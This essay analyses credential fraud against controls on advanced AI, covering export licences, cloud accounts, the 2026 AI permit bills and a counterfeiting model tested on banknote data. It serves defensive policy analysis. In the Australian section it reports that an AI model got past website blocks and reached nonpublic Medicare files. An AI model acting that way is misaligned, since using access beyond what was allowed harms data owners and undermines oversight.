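# Counterfeiting and the Value of Credentials: What It Means for Licences That Control AI Training and Deployment

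## The licences, keys and accounts that control access to advanced AI

A credential is a document, key or account that shows that its holder has permission to do something. Passports, medical licences and passwords to company cloud accounts are all credentials. Credentials save people a lot of checking. An employer who sees a degree certificate, for example, does not have to examine the graduate again. But the more a credential is worth, the more effort people seem to put into forging it, stealing it or obtaining it by deceit.

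That claim bears on AI because governments and companies increasingly use credentials to control advanced AI. Exporters need licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to some countries. Developers open some models only to customers they have vetted. US legislators have proposed requiring a permit to train the largest models. Each of these controls withholds something scarce from people without the right credential, which makes the credential valuable. If more valuable credentials attract more fraud, the strictest controls will face the most determined fraud, and a regulator who expects only as much cheating as occurred under a lax regime will be underprepared.

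One answer is value-proportional verification, or checking a credential more thoroughly the more it is worth or the more harm its misuse could do. Whether it works depends on the exact claim and which credentials it covers.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

Suppose a data centre company wants to buy 500 AI servers from a foreign manufacturer. The chips inside are under export controls, which means the manufacturer's government restricts where they may go. So the manufacturer asks for an end-user certificate, a statement signed by the buyer about who will use the servers and where. In this example, the buyer's trade ministry also certifies the statement. The ministry is the issuer, which grants the credential. The buyer is the holder, which presents it. The manufacturer is the verifier, which checks it before giving access, in this case by shipping the servers.

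In practice, one party often has more than one role. Many end-user certificates have no ministry's stamp, so the buyer both issues and holds them. The certificate is a promise about what the buyer will do, and the verifier has only the buyer's word for it. The manufacturer usually attaches the certificate to its application for an export licence. The licensing authority then becomes a second verifier of the certificate and issues a new credential, the licence, which the manufacturer holds and customs officers check. A genuine licence can therefore rest on a false certificate. The manufacturer also has a conflict of interest as a verifier, because it earns money if the certificate is accepted.

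The same roles appear in studies of credential fraud. *Cerberus* (Tariq, Haq and Ali, 2019), a design for checking university degrees, has universities as issuers, graduates as holders and employers as verifiers. It adds accreditation bodies, which vouch for the issuers. It also assumes that any of these parties may be dishonest and that several may collude, and it cites real cases of each.

### Five ways to defeat a credential system

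A buyer with no right to the servers has several options. Forgery means making a false credential or altering a real one, for instance by faking the ministry's stamp or changing the number of servers on a licence from 50 to 500. Theft means using someone else's real credential, such as another company's cloud account. Fraudulent issuance means getting a real credential from the issuer through false statements or an insider, as when a front company names a harmless end user or an official takes a bribe. Diversion happens after the credential is issued, when the holder passes the goods or the access to someone it does not cover. Avoidance means doing without the credential, for instance by making do with chips that need no licence.

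Only forgery is counterfeiting in the strict sense, because a credential is counterfeit only if the issuer did not grant it in its present form. A stolen certificate is therefore not counterfeit, and neither is one that the buyer got by lying to the ministry, since the ministry did grant it. Diversion involves a valid credential, and avoidance involves no credential at all. A technology that made forgery impossible would not prevent theft, lying to the ministry, diversion or avoidance.

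Using a stolen signing key involves both theft and forgery. A signing key is the secret number an issuer uses to mark credentials as genuine. Someone who steals it once can keep issuing credentials that pass the check. Those credentials are forgeries because the issuer never granted them, but inspecting them will not reveal this.

Universities have long faced most of these attacks. Tariq and colleagues call forgery "document fraud" and fraudulent issuance through insiders "institutional fraud", as when a registrar adds an unearned degree to the official record. They judge institutional fraud more reliable than forgery because the university's own records confirm the degree. Their example is Busoga University in Uganda, which came under investigation in 2016 for issuing more than 1,000 degrees to South Sudanese students, most of them military officers seeking government posts.

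Diploma mills are harder to classify, because the certificate is exactly what its issuer granted but the issuer is fictitious. It seems best to treat the university as the counterfeit. Axact, a company based in Pakistan, ran more than 370 such mills. Accreditors can be faked too, as when a man in Connecticut who sold fake degrees also ran a fictitious accreditation council to vouch for them.

Attacks other than counterfeiting count too, mainly because the attacker wants servers and will take the easiest route to them. If the ministry introduces a stamp that nobody can copy and the next buyer bribes an official, the number of forgeries will fall, but only because the method has changed. Here, the counterfeiting pressure on a credential means the total effort that people spend on obtaining or imitating it illegitimately. That total includes forgery, theft and fraudulent issuance. It also includes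 diversion when the holder planned it from the start, since the application then contained a lie.

Avoidance is not counted in the total, but it limits it. Nobody will pay more for a false credential than it costs to manage without one, so a credential is worth only what it adds over the next best option, not the full value of what it unlocks. For AI models, the next best option may be quite good. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), describes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as easy to adopt and hard to control after release. If such a model does most of what an attacker needs, an account with a restricted model is worth only the extra that the restricted model provides.

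### Three readings of the claim

"Fraud follows value" can mean that when a credential becomes more valuable, people put more effort into each forgery, that they make more forgeries, or that a larger share of the credentials presented are false. People who cite the claim seldom say which they mean, and one of these can rise while another falls.

In another invented example, the server manufacturer receives 1,000 certificates in one year, 10 of them false. AI servers then become more valuable, which attracts more buyers, both honest and dishonest, and the next year the manufacturer receives 5,000 certificates, 25 of them false. There are two and a half times as many forgeries as before, but the false share has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The manufacturer then starts telephoning the ministry about every certificate. Casual forgers give up, and only three serious ones remain, each of whom puts in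 twenty times as much effort as a forger used to. The number of forgeries falls sharply, but the total effort put into forgery rises from 25 units to 60.

Figures on fake degrees show how easily different measures of counterfeiting are confused. Tariq and colleagues cite an estimate that people in the United States buy more than 50,000 fake PhDs a year, while universities award 40,000 to 45,000. By that estimate, more than half of each year's new doctorates are fake. This share counts fake diplomas when they are sold, whether or not anyone shows them to an employer, and it doesn't measure the effort behind each one. The estimate is also rough, and Tariq and colleagues concede that nobody has concrete figures on credential fraud.

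Another of their figures suggests why a forger's effort need not track the value of the credential. In a British survey, one employer in three did not ask for degree certificates, and 76% of those who did assumed the certificates were genuine. That leaves about 16 employers in 100 who check, so a forger has little reason to do careful work, however much the degree is worth. Effort per forgery depends on both the value of the credential and the quality of the checking, and a study that measures only value will find no clear pattern.

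The most useful measure of counterfeiting depends on the credential. A cloud company or a popular AI service has so many accounts that the number and share of false ones are informative. A permit to train the largest models would probably have dozens of holders, so one false permit would move the share by a percentage point or more, and several years might pass without a case. Neither would be very informative. The important measure for such a permit is how much a single well-funded attacker is prepared to spend.

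### Value to the attacker and harm to the public

Credential value means what an illegitimate holder gains, which is separate from the harm that misuse does to other people. Tariq and colleagues list doctors, nurses and pilots among the people implicated in fake-degree scandals. An impostor nurse may gain about the same salary as an impostor bookkeeper but will endanger far more lives.

The market value of an AI credential is an even weaker guide to the harm its misuse could cause. Someone who resells stolen access to a commercial model may make good money from customers who use it for homework, while someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon may have no financial motive and may need only an ordinary account for a few days. An attacker whose only aim is damage values the credential for the harm it makes possible, but no market price will reflect that.

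The expected harm from fraud is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success causes. The more a credential is worth to attackers, the more attempts they make. Its value also raises the chance of success, since better-funded attempts presumably succeed more often. Harm to the public enters only as the last factor.

This matters for value-proportional verification because its definition calls for more checking the more a credential is worth or the more harm its misuse could do, and those are different policies. A provider that based its checks on the size of the customer's bill would check a large bank closely and the lone buyer of a cheap subscription hardly at all. If it considered only possible harm, it could overlook a low-risk credential that thieves find profitable. Anyone who proposes proportional checks has to say which measure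 they mean and what happens when the two disagree.

### The AI credentials now in use

Several credentials already stand between a would-be user and advanced AI.

| Credential | Issuer | Holder | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for AI chips | National export authority | Exporter | Customs officers |
| End-user certificate | Buyer, sometimes with a ministry | Buyer | Seller, then the export authority |
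| Verified cloud account | Cloud provider | Customer | The same provider |
| Place in a restricted-access programme for a powerful model | Model developer | Vetted organisation or person | The same developer |
| Registration of a generative AI service in China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Company offering the service | Regulators, app stores, the public |

A cloud provider grants a verified account after a know-your-customer check of the customer's identity, owners and purpose. Restricted-access programmes work in a similar way but admit fewer customers. In both, the same company issues and verifies the credential, so a forged account is of little use because the company can check its own records. An attacker is more likely to steal someone's login or to get a real account by lying in the application, which may involve a forged passport or company papers.

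China's registration system is the closest thing now in force to a government permit for AI services. Since 2023, companies have had to register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, so anyone can detect a false registration number by looking it up. A laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house does not have to register.

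Some proposals would control the computing power itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) groups several of them as a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above a set size. Some parts of the system involve credentials. The most novel is a licence that the chip itself reads, without which it will not run at full capacity or at all. Other parts, such as production quotas and built-in ceilings on computation, involve no credentials because nobody has to present proof of permission. Chip registries and location checks after sale would address diversion, which inspecting paperwork at the time of sale cannot catch. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that some of these measures are not ready to deploy, especially those that require changes to hardware.

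### Permits and duties in the bills of 2026

Four proposals from the second half of 2026 show how differently governments might control access to advanced AI. They vary in how much they would require of AI companies, but the relevant difference here is whether they would issue anyone a credential.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, would create two credentials, a charter for the company and an approval for what it releases. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people across most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI short of that level, a line that Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, puts at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training.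 The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

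Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the scheme as a permitting process. Companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, and the secretary could move the threshold as the technology advanced. This power matters because developers could avoid a fixed threshold by using less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a capable model needs, so dangerous models would soon fall below a fixed line. Developers of those models would not need a charter, real or counterfeit.

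Forging a charter to deceive the department would be pointless, because the department knows whom it has chartered and could enter the data centre to check. A forged charter could deceive only third parties who had to ask for one, such as a cloud company renting out thousands of chips, and a public list of charter holders would prevent most of that. Obtaining a real charter by fraud looks like the more serious threat. A company might understate the size of a planned training run or leave a troubling capability out of its plans. Capabilities would matter a good deal because the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

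Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins adds ten-year industry bans for individual employees. Penalties this heavy should deter some fraud, but they also make a charter more valuable to a company that cannot get one honestly, because carrying on without one becomes much worse.

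*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the present Republican Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats won a majority in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Some of them want to make a pause a top priority, but Wilkins reported that it was still unclear in mid-November whether moderates would agree. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

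The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a licence for organisations that verify AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says its provisions apply to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Large developers would have to report safety incidents, and publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights and decisions on deployment. None of these requirements is a permit, but the very largest developers would also have to retain independent verification organisations, which would need a licence from an under secretary in the Department of Commerce.

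So the auditor holds the credential, not the developer. An auditor's licence would bring in fees, but it would be worth far less than a right to train frontier models. The danger is closer to accreditation fraud in higher education, where the body that vouches for others is compromised or invented. A handful of very large AI companies would be unlikely to hire a fictitious auditor by mistake. A real auditor that is too eager to please its client is more plausible, and checking its licence would not reveal the problem. The FRONTIER Act faces the same January deadline as the Sanders bill.

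Australia announced a plan on 10 November 2026 that would place six duties on frontier AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks from their models, permit independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety and security frameworks, and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has given no date for legislation. The six duties do not include holding a licence, so there would be no credential to forge, steal or lend. A company could still lie in an incident report, and the regulator would need ways to find out.

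The plan came out alongside the findings of a review into an incident on 18 June 2026. An OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got past website blocks and reached nonpublic files on a Medicare statistics portal. The government's description suggests that the model went around the blocks without presenting a false credential.

The British proposals are the least settled. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026. The report is not binding, but by convention the government replies within two months. The United Kingdom has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to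 restrict or halt deployment.

Most of these would become duties on developers or powers for the state. Requiring safety evidence before release would be another duty if companies merely had to file the evidence. If they had to wait for a regulator to accept it, the acceptance would be a credential, and a valuable one, since they couldn't launch the product without it. The committee also observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law. A British clearance would therefore control access to the British market, and its value to a forger would depend on how much that market was worth and how easily users could get the same model from abroad.

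## A model of counterfeiting, tested on banknotes

Banknotes are a good test of whether fraud increases with value. A banknote is much like a credential, since it gives its holder a claim to goods and a shopkeeper has to decide whether it is genuine. Everyone knows its value, and central banks and police count the fakes they find by denomination, while nobody has comparable figures for fake degrees.

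*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) used such counts to test a mathematical model of counterfeiters and the people they try to fool. Earlier models had mostly treated the chance of catching a fake as fixed or random. In this one, the chance depends on how good the fake is and how hard people look, both of which change with the value of the note.

### The counterfeiter's side

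A counterfeiter in the model decides whether to go into business and, if so, how good to make the fakes. Making fakes of quality q costs c(q), and each improvement costs more than the last. The people who receive notes decide how much effort e to spend checking each one. The chance v that someone who is offered a fake catches it rises with effort and falls with quality. Quercioli and Smith assume that if fakes become twice as good, people must try twice as hard to catch the same fraction. In symbols, e = qχ(v), where χ(v) is the effort needed to reach a detection rate of v against a fake of quality 1.

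A counterfeiter who prints a batch of notes makes a profit of

f(v)xΔ − c(q) − ℓ

Here Δ is the face value of each note, x is the number of notes in the batch, and f(v) is the fraction that get into circulation, which falls as detection improves. Their product is the revenue. The counterfeiter must subtract the cost of quality and the expected punishment, ℓ, from this revenue. The expected punishment is the same for every denomination.

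Anyone in the model may become a counterfeiter. If counterfeiting were profitable, more people would do it, fakes would become more common, and the public would check notes more carefully until the profit was gone. So in equilibrium the profit must be zero. That condition and the counterfeiter's choice of the most profitable quality together determine q and v. No one counterfeits notes of very low value, because the revenue would not cover the punishment even if the public never checked them.

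### The checker's side

Someone who receives a note loses its value only if the note is fake, he misses this, and the next person catches it. He therefore chooses his effort to keep the following total as low as possible:

e + κ(1 − v)δ(v)Δ

The false share, κ, is the fraction of notes changing hands that are fake. The discovery rate, δ(v), is the chance that the next recipient catches a fake. With probability β that recipient is a bank, which catches fakes at a fixed rate α. Otherwise it is another member of the public, who catches them at rate v. So δ(v) = βα + (1 − β)v. Quercioli and Smith fixed the banks' rate because tellers said they followed set procedures and had no incentive to look harder at higher denominations.

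People stop checking when a little more effort would cost as much as it saves. Solving for the false share at that point gives

κ = qχ′(v) / (δ(v)Δ)

χ′(v) is the rate at which the necessary effort rises with the detection rate, so the top of the fraction is the cost of catching slightly more fakes. The bottom is the loss that a missed fake can be expected to cause. The formula may look backwards, since one would expect the number of fakes to determine how hard people check. But the counterfeiters' side has already fixed v, and the false share has to be whatever makes people willing to check that hard. If fakes were rarer than this, people would grow careless, counterfeiting would pay, and more fakes would appear.

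Face value is in the denominator because people have more reason to check a valuable note carefully, even if fakes of it are rare. A more valuable note can therefore have a lower share of fakes.

### A worked example

Quercioli and Smith give an example in which c(q) = q⁵ and χ(v) = v³ (they call the two exponents A and B). The example has no police, so f(v) = 1 − v. With x = 2, ℓ = 10, α = 0.8 and β = 0.25, the equations reduce to v = (15/16)(1 − 5/Δ) and q⁵ = (Δ − 5)/8.

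For a note worth 100, the detection rate is 15/16 × 0.95, or about 0.89. Quality is the fifth root of 95/8, which is 1.64. Checking effort is 1.64 × 0.89³, or 1.16. The discovery rate is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.89, or 0.87. The false share is therefore (1.64 × 3 × 0.89²) / (0.87 × 100), about 4.5%. The table gives the same quantities for notes of other values, and its last column is explained below.

| Face value | Forgery quality | Detection rate | Checking effort | False share | Counterfeiters' total outlay per genuine note |
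|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.66 | 16% | 0.003 | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 47% | 0.09 | 10.9% | 0.60 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 63% | 0.26 | 12.2% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 89% | 1.16 | 4.5% | 3.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.62 | 93% | 2.13 | 0.8% | 6.85 |

Nobody forges notes worth 5 or less. Above that, the false share climbs quickly to a peak of about 12% for notes worth a little under 15, then falls towards zero. Checking effort keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It grows twelvefold between 10 and 100, and only by 84% between 100 and 1,000. The detection rate never exceeds 15/16, or about 94%. (A caption in the paper gives this limit as 0.8, but the formula yields 15/16.)

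Counterfeiters spend more on quality as face value rises, from 0.6 per batch at a face value of 10 to 124 at a face value of 1,000. Quality only triples over that range, because each improvement costs much more than the last.

The equations also give the counterfeiting pressure on each note. Since profits are zero, counterfeiters' total spending, including expected punishment, equals the face value of the fakes they get into circulation. In a steady state, this equals the value of the fakes that the public and the banks later catch, which is δ(v)κΔ per genuine note, or qχ′(v). Both q and χ′(v) rise with face value, so total spending per genuine note rises too, even where the false share is falling. In this model, then, "fraud follows value" is true of the effort per forgery and of the total effort, but it is true of the false share only for notes of fairly low value.

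### Dollar notes

Quercioli and Smith tested the model mainly on records from the US Secret Service, to which everyone in the United States must hand over counterfeit money. From 1995 to 2004, the records cover about 5.6 million seized notes, which police confiscated before they entered circulation, and 8.5 million passed notes, which fooled at least one person before someone found them. Some of the series run longer.

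| Note | Fakes passed per year per million genuine notes | Face value of those fakes | Share of passed fakes made digitally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2.0 | $2 | – |
| $5 | 19.5 | $97 | 81% |
| $10 | 71.2 | $712 | 72% |
| $20 | 72.0 | $1,441 | 77% |
| $50 | 49.9 | $2,497 | 75% |
| $100 | 81.4 | $8,143 | 43% |

The figures fit the model well at low denominations. Fake $1 notes are very rare, and the rate rises steeply up to $10. Quercioli and Smith acknowledge that the American data do not show the predicted fall at high denominations. The rate dips at $50 but is highest at $100. The $100 note stands out even more when the rate is measured per transaction, because a $20 note changes hands more often. The peak could lie above $100, so the data do not refute the model, but they leave its most surprising prediction untested.

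The total face value of the fakes is a better guide to counterfeiting pressure than their number, because it is what the counterfeiters took in. It rises with each larger denomination, even at $50, where the number of fakes drops. From $1 to $100 it grows about four thousandfold, while the value of the note grows a hundredfold.

The quality of counterfeits also rises with the value of the note, mostly in a single jump between $50 and $100. Digital fakes, made with scanners and colour printers, are cheap and usually crude. They were about three quarters or more of the fakes that people accepted from $5 to $50, but under half at $100. Judson and Porter found a sharper divide in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation Worldwide*. Better-made fakes were nearly three quarters of the accepted counterfeit $100 notes, under a fifth of the $50 notes, and less than 5% of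 the $20 notes and below. Secret Service staff told them that a high-grade fake $100 note could cost more than $50 to produce and distribute.

The ratio of seized to passed notes provides another test. If all fakes were equally good, then for counterfeiters to break even, a fake $10 note would have to get through half as often as a fake $5 note, and a fake $100 note a twentieth as often. About 67% of fake $5 notes and 36% of fake $100 notes actually got through. Higher-value notes are riskier to pass, but much less so than if counterfeiters didn't also improve the quality. Quercioli and Smith estimate from the same figures that the average cost of a fake, including expected punishment, is up to $3.37 for a $5 note and $35.70 for a $100 note. So effort per fake rose about tenfold while face value rose twentyfold.

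I find their last test the most persuasive because it concerns the checking itself. Commercial banks send worn and surplus notes to the Federal Reserve, which finds the fakes that everyone else has missed. The Federal Reserve's share of all the fakes found was highest for the $1 note and fell with each higher denomination up to $50, even though the fakes of low notes are the crudest. People hardly look at a $1 note, so even a bad fake goes unnoticed. The $100 note is an exception, probably because its fakes are good enough to get past bank tellers who check every denomination in the same way.

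### Euro and Canadian notes

Quercioli and Smith used the euro to test the prediction that the counterfeiting rate falls at the highest denominations. From 2002 to 2013, the rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200 note. This fits the model, but the comparison covers only two denominations, and the pattern no longer holds.

According to the European Central Bank, there were 14 fakes for every million genuine euro notes in 2025. The €200 note accounted for 3.3% of the fakes and the €500 note for 0.8%. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 50 euro banknote accounts for almost half of all banknotes* gives their shares of the notes in circulation as 2.7% and 0.7%, so both had roughly 17 fakes per million genuine notes. Absolute counts give the same rate for the €500 note. The European Central Bank reports about 31.3 billion notes in circulation, which at the overall rate implies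 some 438,000 fakes, including about 3,500 €500 notes. It counted about 207 million genuine €500 notes in early 2026.

The same calculation gives about 24 fakes per million for the €20 note, 15 for the €50 and 8 for the €100. The share of fakes now falls from €20 to €100 and then roughly doubles. In Germany, fakes of the €100 and €200 notes declined markedly in 2025, and the Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeit banknotes in circulation* reports that counterfeiters concentrated on simple fakes of medium-value notes. This is consistent with counterfeiting peaking at medium values, but the euro is no longer good evidence that the most valuable notes have the fewest fakes.

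Between 1970 and 1976, Canada introduced colour notes one denomination at a time, keeping the same face values. The rate of passed fakes fell by 99% for the $5, $10 and $20 notes, by 98% for the $50 and by 93% for the $100. Colour printing was rare at the time, so the change made counterfeiting much more expensive, and anyone could see at a glance whether a note had the right colours. But Quercioli and Smith say only that the change nearly stopped counterfeiting for a while.

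### Australia's $50 and $100 notes

The model can be tested on Australian data that Quercioli and Smith did not use. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Detected Australian counterfeits by denomination* gives the number of fakes per million genuine notes since 2003.

| Note | Year to June 2015 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $20 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| $50 | 60.6 | 4.1 |
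| $100 | 12.3 | 11.3 |

The 2015 figures closely match the model's prediction, rising to $50 and then falling by four fifths at $100. The central bank's explanation also resembles the model. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) suggests that low-value notes are not worth the cost of counterfeiting and the risk of prison. It also suggests that people inspect $100 notes more closely, so counterfeiters attempt them only with fakes that are likely to pass. It adds that people withdraw $50 notes from cash machines and use them in everyday transactions more often than any other note. This heavy use alone could explain much of the peak at $50.

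By 2025 the peak had gone. The rate for the $50 note had fallen by 93%, while the rate for the $100 note had barely changed, which left the $100 as the most counterfeited note even though face values were the same as before. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022), police had shut down several large operations, and a single suspected counterfeiter who specialised in the $100 note appeared to be driving the shift. The average quality of the fakes was at its lowest in a decade even though half of them were now $100 notes, the opposite of what the model predicts. When a few counterfeiters make most of the fakes, one arrest can change the figures more than any difference in face value.

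The new banknotes that Australia introduced from 2016 also reduced counterfeiting. After allowing for police action and other factors, the central bank estimated in 2022 that each rise of ten percentage points in the new notes' share of $50 and $100 notes reduced detected fakes by about 70 a month, or 5%. It found no effect for lower denominations. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records about 0.2 fakes per million of the new notes in 2024/25 and 11 per million of the old ones. But the old notes remain valid and still make up four fifths of the $100 notes in circulation, so counterfeiters copy those. An issuer of AI licences who introduced a secure new format but still accepted the old one would have the same problem.

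Fakes detected in circulation can also be a poor measure of what counterfeiters are trying to do, because the official rate leaves out everything seized at the border. Border officers intercepted about 550,000 fake Australian notes in 2018 and 2019, while the central bank received only about 17,000 fakes from circulation in 2021. *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officers more recently found over $2.5 million in fake notes in 14 months. The fakes detected in circulation in 2024/25 had a face value of just under $600,000.

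### Cheaper forgery, cheaper checks and heavier penalties

Quercioli and Smith prove that when forgery gets cheaper, counterfeiters make better fakes, people check harder, and the share of notes that are fake still rises. The detection rate falls if the cost of extra quality drops faster than the total cost of making a fake. In their worked example, cutting the cost of every level of quality by 90% would raise quality, checking effort and the fake share by 58% each. For a note worth 100, the fake share would rise from 4.5% to 7.1%.

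The spread of digital printing tested the theorem. Between 1995 and 1998, the digital share of passed fake $20 notes rose from 14% to 88%. Since 1970, the rate of passed fakes had risen by 75%, and the fraction of fakes that got into circulation had risen from roughly 10% to 80%. Both changes fit the theory. The prediction about quality fits less well, since the new digital fakes were mostly crude. In Australia, cheap printing first improved the average fake and later made it easier to produce bad fakes on plastic. Generative AI could have a similar effect on forged identity papers and company documents.

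Easier checking has the opposite effect. In the example, if every level of detection took half the effort, the false share would halve at every face value. This suggests that a regulator may gain more from a quick, reliable way to look up a licence than from asking sellers to be more vigilant.

Heavier punishment also reduces counterfeiting, but people respond by checking less carefully, and a fixed punishment matters less as the potential gain grows. Doubling the punishment in the example would end the counterfeiting of notes worth 10. It would reduce the false share from 4.5% to 4.2% for notes worth 100 and make almost no difference for notes worth 1,000. The long prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill would probably deter small-time fraudsters more than someone for whom a frontier training run is worth billions.

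### Who pays when an AI licence is false

The most important assumption for AI licences is that the person who accepts a fake bears the loss. The Reserve Bank of Australia, for example, deliberately does not reimburse people for counterfeit banknotes, because that would encourage counterfeiting. In 2019 it calculated that an average shop had to sell about $2,200 worth of goods to make up for one fake $100 note. Even so, more than half of Australians surveyed said they rarely or never check their notes.

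By contrast, a company that sells AI servers to a buyer with a false end-user certificate still gets paid. If the servers end up with a foreign military, most of the harm falls on other people, and the company loses only if someone traces the servers and it then faces a fine or a damaged reputation. Similarly, a cloud provider loses little directly from a fraudulent customer who pays on time.

Adding one term to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose verifiers bear only a share s of the loss. They now minimise e + sκ(1 − v)δ(v)Δ, and the false share becomes

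κ = qχ′(v) / (sδ(v)Δ)

This is the original false share multiplied by 1/s. The counterfeiter's profit doesn't change, so quality, the detection rate and checking effort stay the same, but fraud has to become more common before verifiers will check that hard. For a credential worth 100 in the example, the false share doubles from 4.5% to 9% if verifiers bear half the loss, and reaches 45% if they bear a tenth. If they bear a tenth of the loss on a credential worth 10, the required false share is above 100%, so verifiers would check too little to make forgery unprofitable even if every credential they saw was false.

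Fines could push s above 1. If a careless seller stood to lose twice what the credential was worth to the smuggler, the false share would be half what it is at s = 1. The chance of discovery matters just as much as the size of the fine. In the example, the next person to receive a fake worth 100 catches it 87% of the time. If investigators discovered only one false certificate in ten, the false share would be about 39% even if the seller bore the whole loss.

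Several other features of banknotes do not carry over to AI licences:

- **Numbers.** Millions of people handle banknotes, and the model assumes they know roughly how common fakes are. With only a few dozen permits to train the largest models, officials would have little basis for deciding how hard to look.
- **Motive.** Free entry keeps profits at zero because counterfeiters are in it for the money. A state may be willing to make a loss. Quercioli and Smith attribute the best known fake $100 note, which banks could not detect, to North Korea. Judson and Porter could neither confirm nor deny stories that hostile governments were printing dollars.
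- **Method.** The model covers forgery. It can be stretched to cover a false application if q stands for how convincing the front company is. It has no place for a bribed official or for a genuine holder who resells the chips.
- **Repeated use.** A fake note buys its maker something only once, whereas a thief can go on using a stolen signing key.

Losses from AI credentials may also be impossible to reverse. Someone who accepts a fake $100 note loses $100, and the note leaves circulation once somebody catches it, but nobody can recall a powerful model after a thief has copied it. A low false share is therefore not very reassuring. In the example, it falls below 1% for the most valuable notes, but at least one attempt in sixteen succeeds whatever the note is worth. Detection stays imperfect because people would check less carefully if fakes disappeared. The same problem arises in inspection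 games, which model how often an inspector should check. Central banks can tolerate that success rate, but if a single misuse of a credential would be a disaster, officials would have to check much harder than the number of known frauds seems to justify.

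## Models of how much checking a valuable credential needs

Value-proportional verification can mean several policies. Let V be the value of a credential, measured by either the cheat's gain or the harm to the public. Under proportional spending, the verifier spends a fixed fraction of V on each check. At 1%, it would spend $100 checking a cloud account with a V of $10,000 and $5 million checking a permit with a V of $500 million. Under rising odds of inspection, all inspections are equally thorough but become more likely as V grows, so officials might inspect one small buyer in twenty and one large buyer in two. Under stepped proof, the issuer sorts credentials by V into a few levels and asks for the same evidence from everyone within a level.

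These policies diverge as V grows. Spending can keep rising after a probability has reached its limit of 100%. Stepped proof requirements stay flat and then jump, which gives buyers a reason to split a purchase into parts that each fall below the next step.

### Levels of proof in identity checks and banking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules on how federal agencies should establish who is using an online service. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) define three identity assurance levels (IALs), each of which adds to the requirements of the one below.

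| Level | What the user can typically do | Proof of identity | Attacks the level aims to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | See and change limited personal information, but not commit fraud directly | Personal details that match reliable records | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | Change financial details, such as where a payment goes, or see other people's data | More documents, and stricter checks that they belong to the applicant | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, theft of documents |
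| IAL3 | Administer systems or reach large sets of sensitive records | A supervised session on site with a trained agent, and a biometric such as a fingerprint | Advanced forgery, theft and deception |

An agency chooses the level by asking what would happen if an intruder got in. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, it lists everyone who could be harmed, including people who never use the service, and rates the impact as low, moderate or high. For a water treatment plant's control system, this includes the people who drink the water. The proof required therefore rises with the potential harm, regardless of what the intruder stands to gain. Agencies also rate each group of users separately, since a technician who runs the plant can do more damage than an auditor who reads its reports. An AI developer could likewise require little proof from people who chat with a model and much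 more from anyone able to copy it.

The levels apply only to natural persons, and the guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues don't cover whether someone is entitled to a service. The director of a front company could therefore pass IAL3 with his own passport and face. This would confirm his identity without establishing what his company will do with the chips.

Anti-money-laundering rules also cover a customer's business and purpose. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, takes a risk-based approach. *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025), from the British Virgin Islands' financial regulator (BVI FSC), explains that banks must identify their risks and take measures in proportion to them. Low-risk customers may get simplified checks, and high-risk customers get enhanced ones.

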